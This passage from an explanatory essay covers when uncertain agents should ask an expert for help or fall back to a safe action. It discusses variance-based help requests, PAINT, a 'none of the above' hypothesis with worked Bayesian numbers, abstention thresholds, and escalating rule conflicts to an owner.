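and the robot asks whenever this reaches a threshold. It doesn't need an expert during training. In one test, it crossed a slippery grid with traps that ended the run, and it learned that its results were most uncertain near the traps. Overall, the method used a limited number of expert calls at least as well as an agent that had made thousands of such calls in training.

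This is close to what the LessWrong commenter proposed, but it can lead a robot to ask for help only where help is worth less. Suppose the robot has an even chance of earning 100 or nothing from one position and is certain to earn nothing from another, while an expert could get it 100 from either. The expert's help is worth 50 in the first position and 100 in the second, but the robot would ask only in the first, because the standard deviation is 50 there and zero in the second. Singi and colleagues argue that an expert has fewer ways to help when the outcome is certain, but this isn't true when the robot is certain to fail.

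An earlier method, PAINT, learns to recognise irreversible states and asks an expert for help when the robot can't avoid entering one. This avoids the problem with variance because the robot also asks for help when disaster is certain. But the robot first has to learn which states are irreversible, and it may not recognise a new kind.

### A hypothesis that every model is wrong

An agent whose models all agree can still be wrong. One remedy is to assign some probability to a "none of the above" hypothesis, under which none of its models is correct.

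Suppose an agent monitors a machine whose sensor can show ten different readings. It has two models of the machine, A and B, which it considers equally likely. It then sees a reading that had a 1% chance under A and a 2% chance under B. By Bayes' rule, its probability for B rises from 50% to 67%, and a second such reading raises it to 80%. The agent has become more confident in B, although B predicted both readings badly.

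Now suppose the agent starts with 45% for each model and 10% for "none of the above". The designer also has to specify how likely each reading is under this third hypothesis, and gives all ten the same chance. The probability of "none of the above" rises to 43% after the first surprising reading and 82% after the second, so the agent can tell that something is wrong with its models.

However, this result depends on how many readings the designer lists, which is arbitrary. If the designer had listed 40 more readings that are practically impossible under A and B, "none of the above" would give each reading a 2% chance, and its own probability after the first surprise would be only 13%. Zhu and colleagues' average for unknown states similarly depended on how the designer divided up the known ones.

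The agent also has to do something with this probability. "None of the above" doesn't predict what any action will lead to, so the designer has to supply the utilities. Let q be its probability. Suppose the agent's best action is worth u if one of its models is right and −L if none is, while the fallback is worth f either way. The fallback is better when

q > (u − f)/(u + L).

This is the abstention rule again, with 1 − q as the probability of being right. If the action is worth 10 when right and −40 when wrong, and the fallback is worth 0, the threshold for q is 20%. The agent with ten possible readings would continue at first and stop after the first surprise. With 50 readings, it would continue even after that surprise.

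Stopping is a good fallback only if it is safe even when the agent's models are wrong. For the drone with a failing motor, switching off in the air is worth −500. If trying to land could not turn out worse than that, no value of q would justify switching off. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback for each setting and test it beforehand, since the agent can't rely on its own models to predict how well it will work.

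A good fallback should also bring the problem to someone who may know what is missing. Switching to a cautious action limits the damage but leaves the agent with the same faulty models. In pjeby's example of a shop whose discount rules conflict, the conflict should be reported to the owner, because only the owner can supply the missing rule. *ImpossibleBench* takes the same approach to contradictory tests by letting the model request human intervention.
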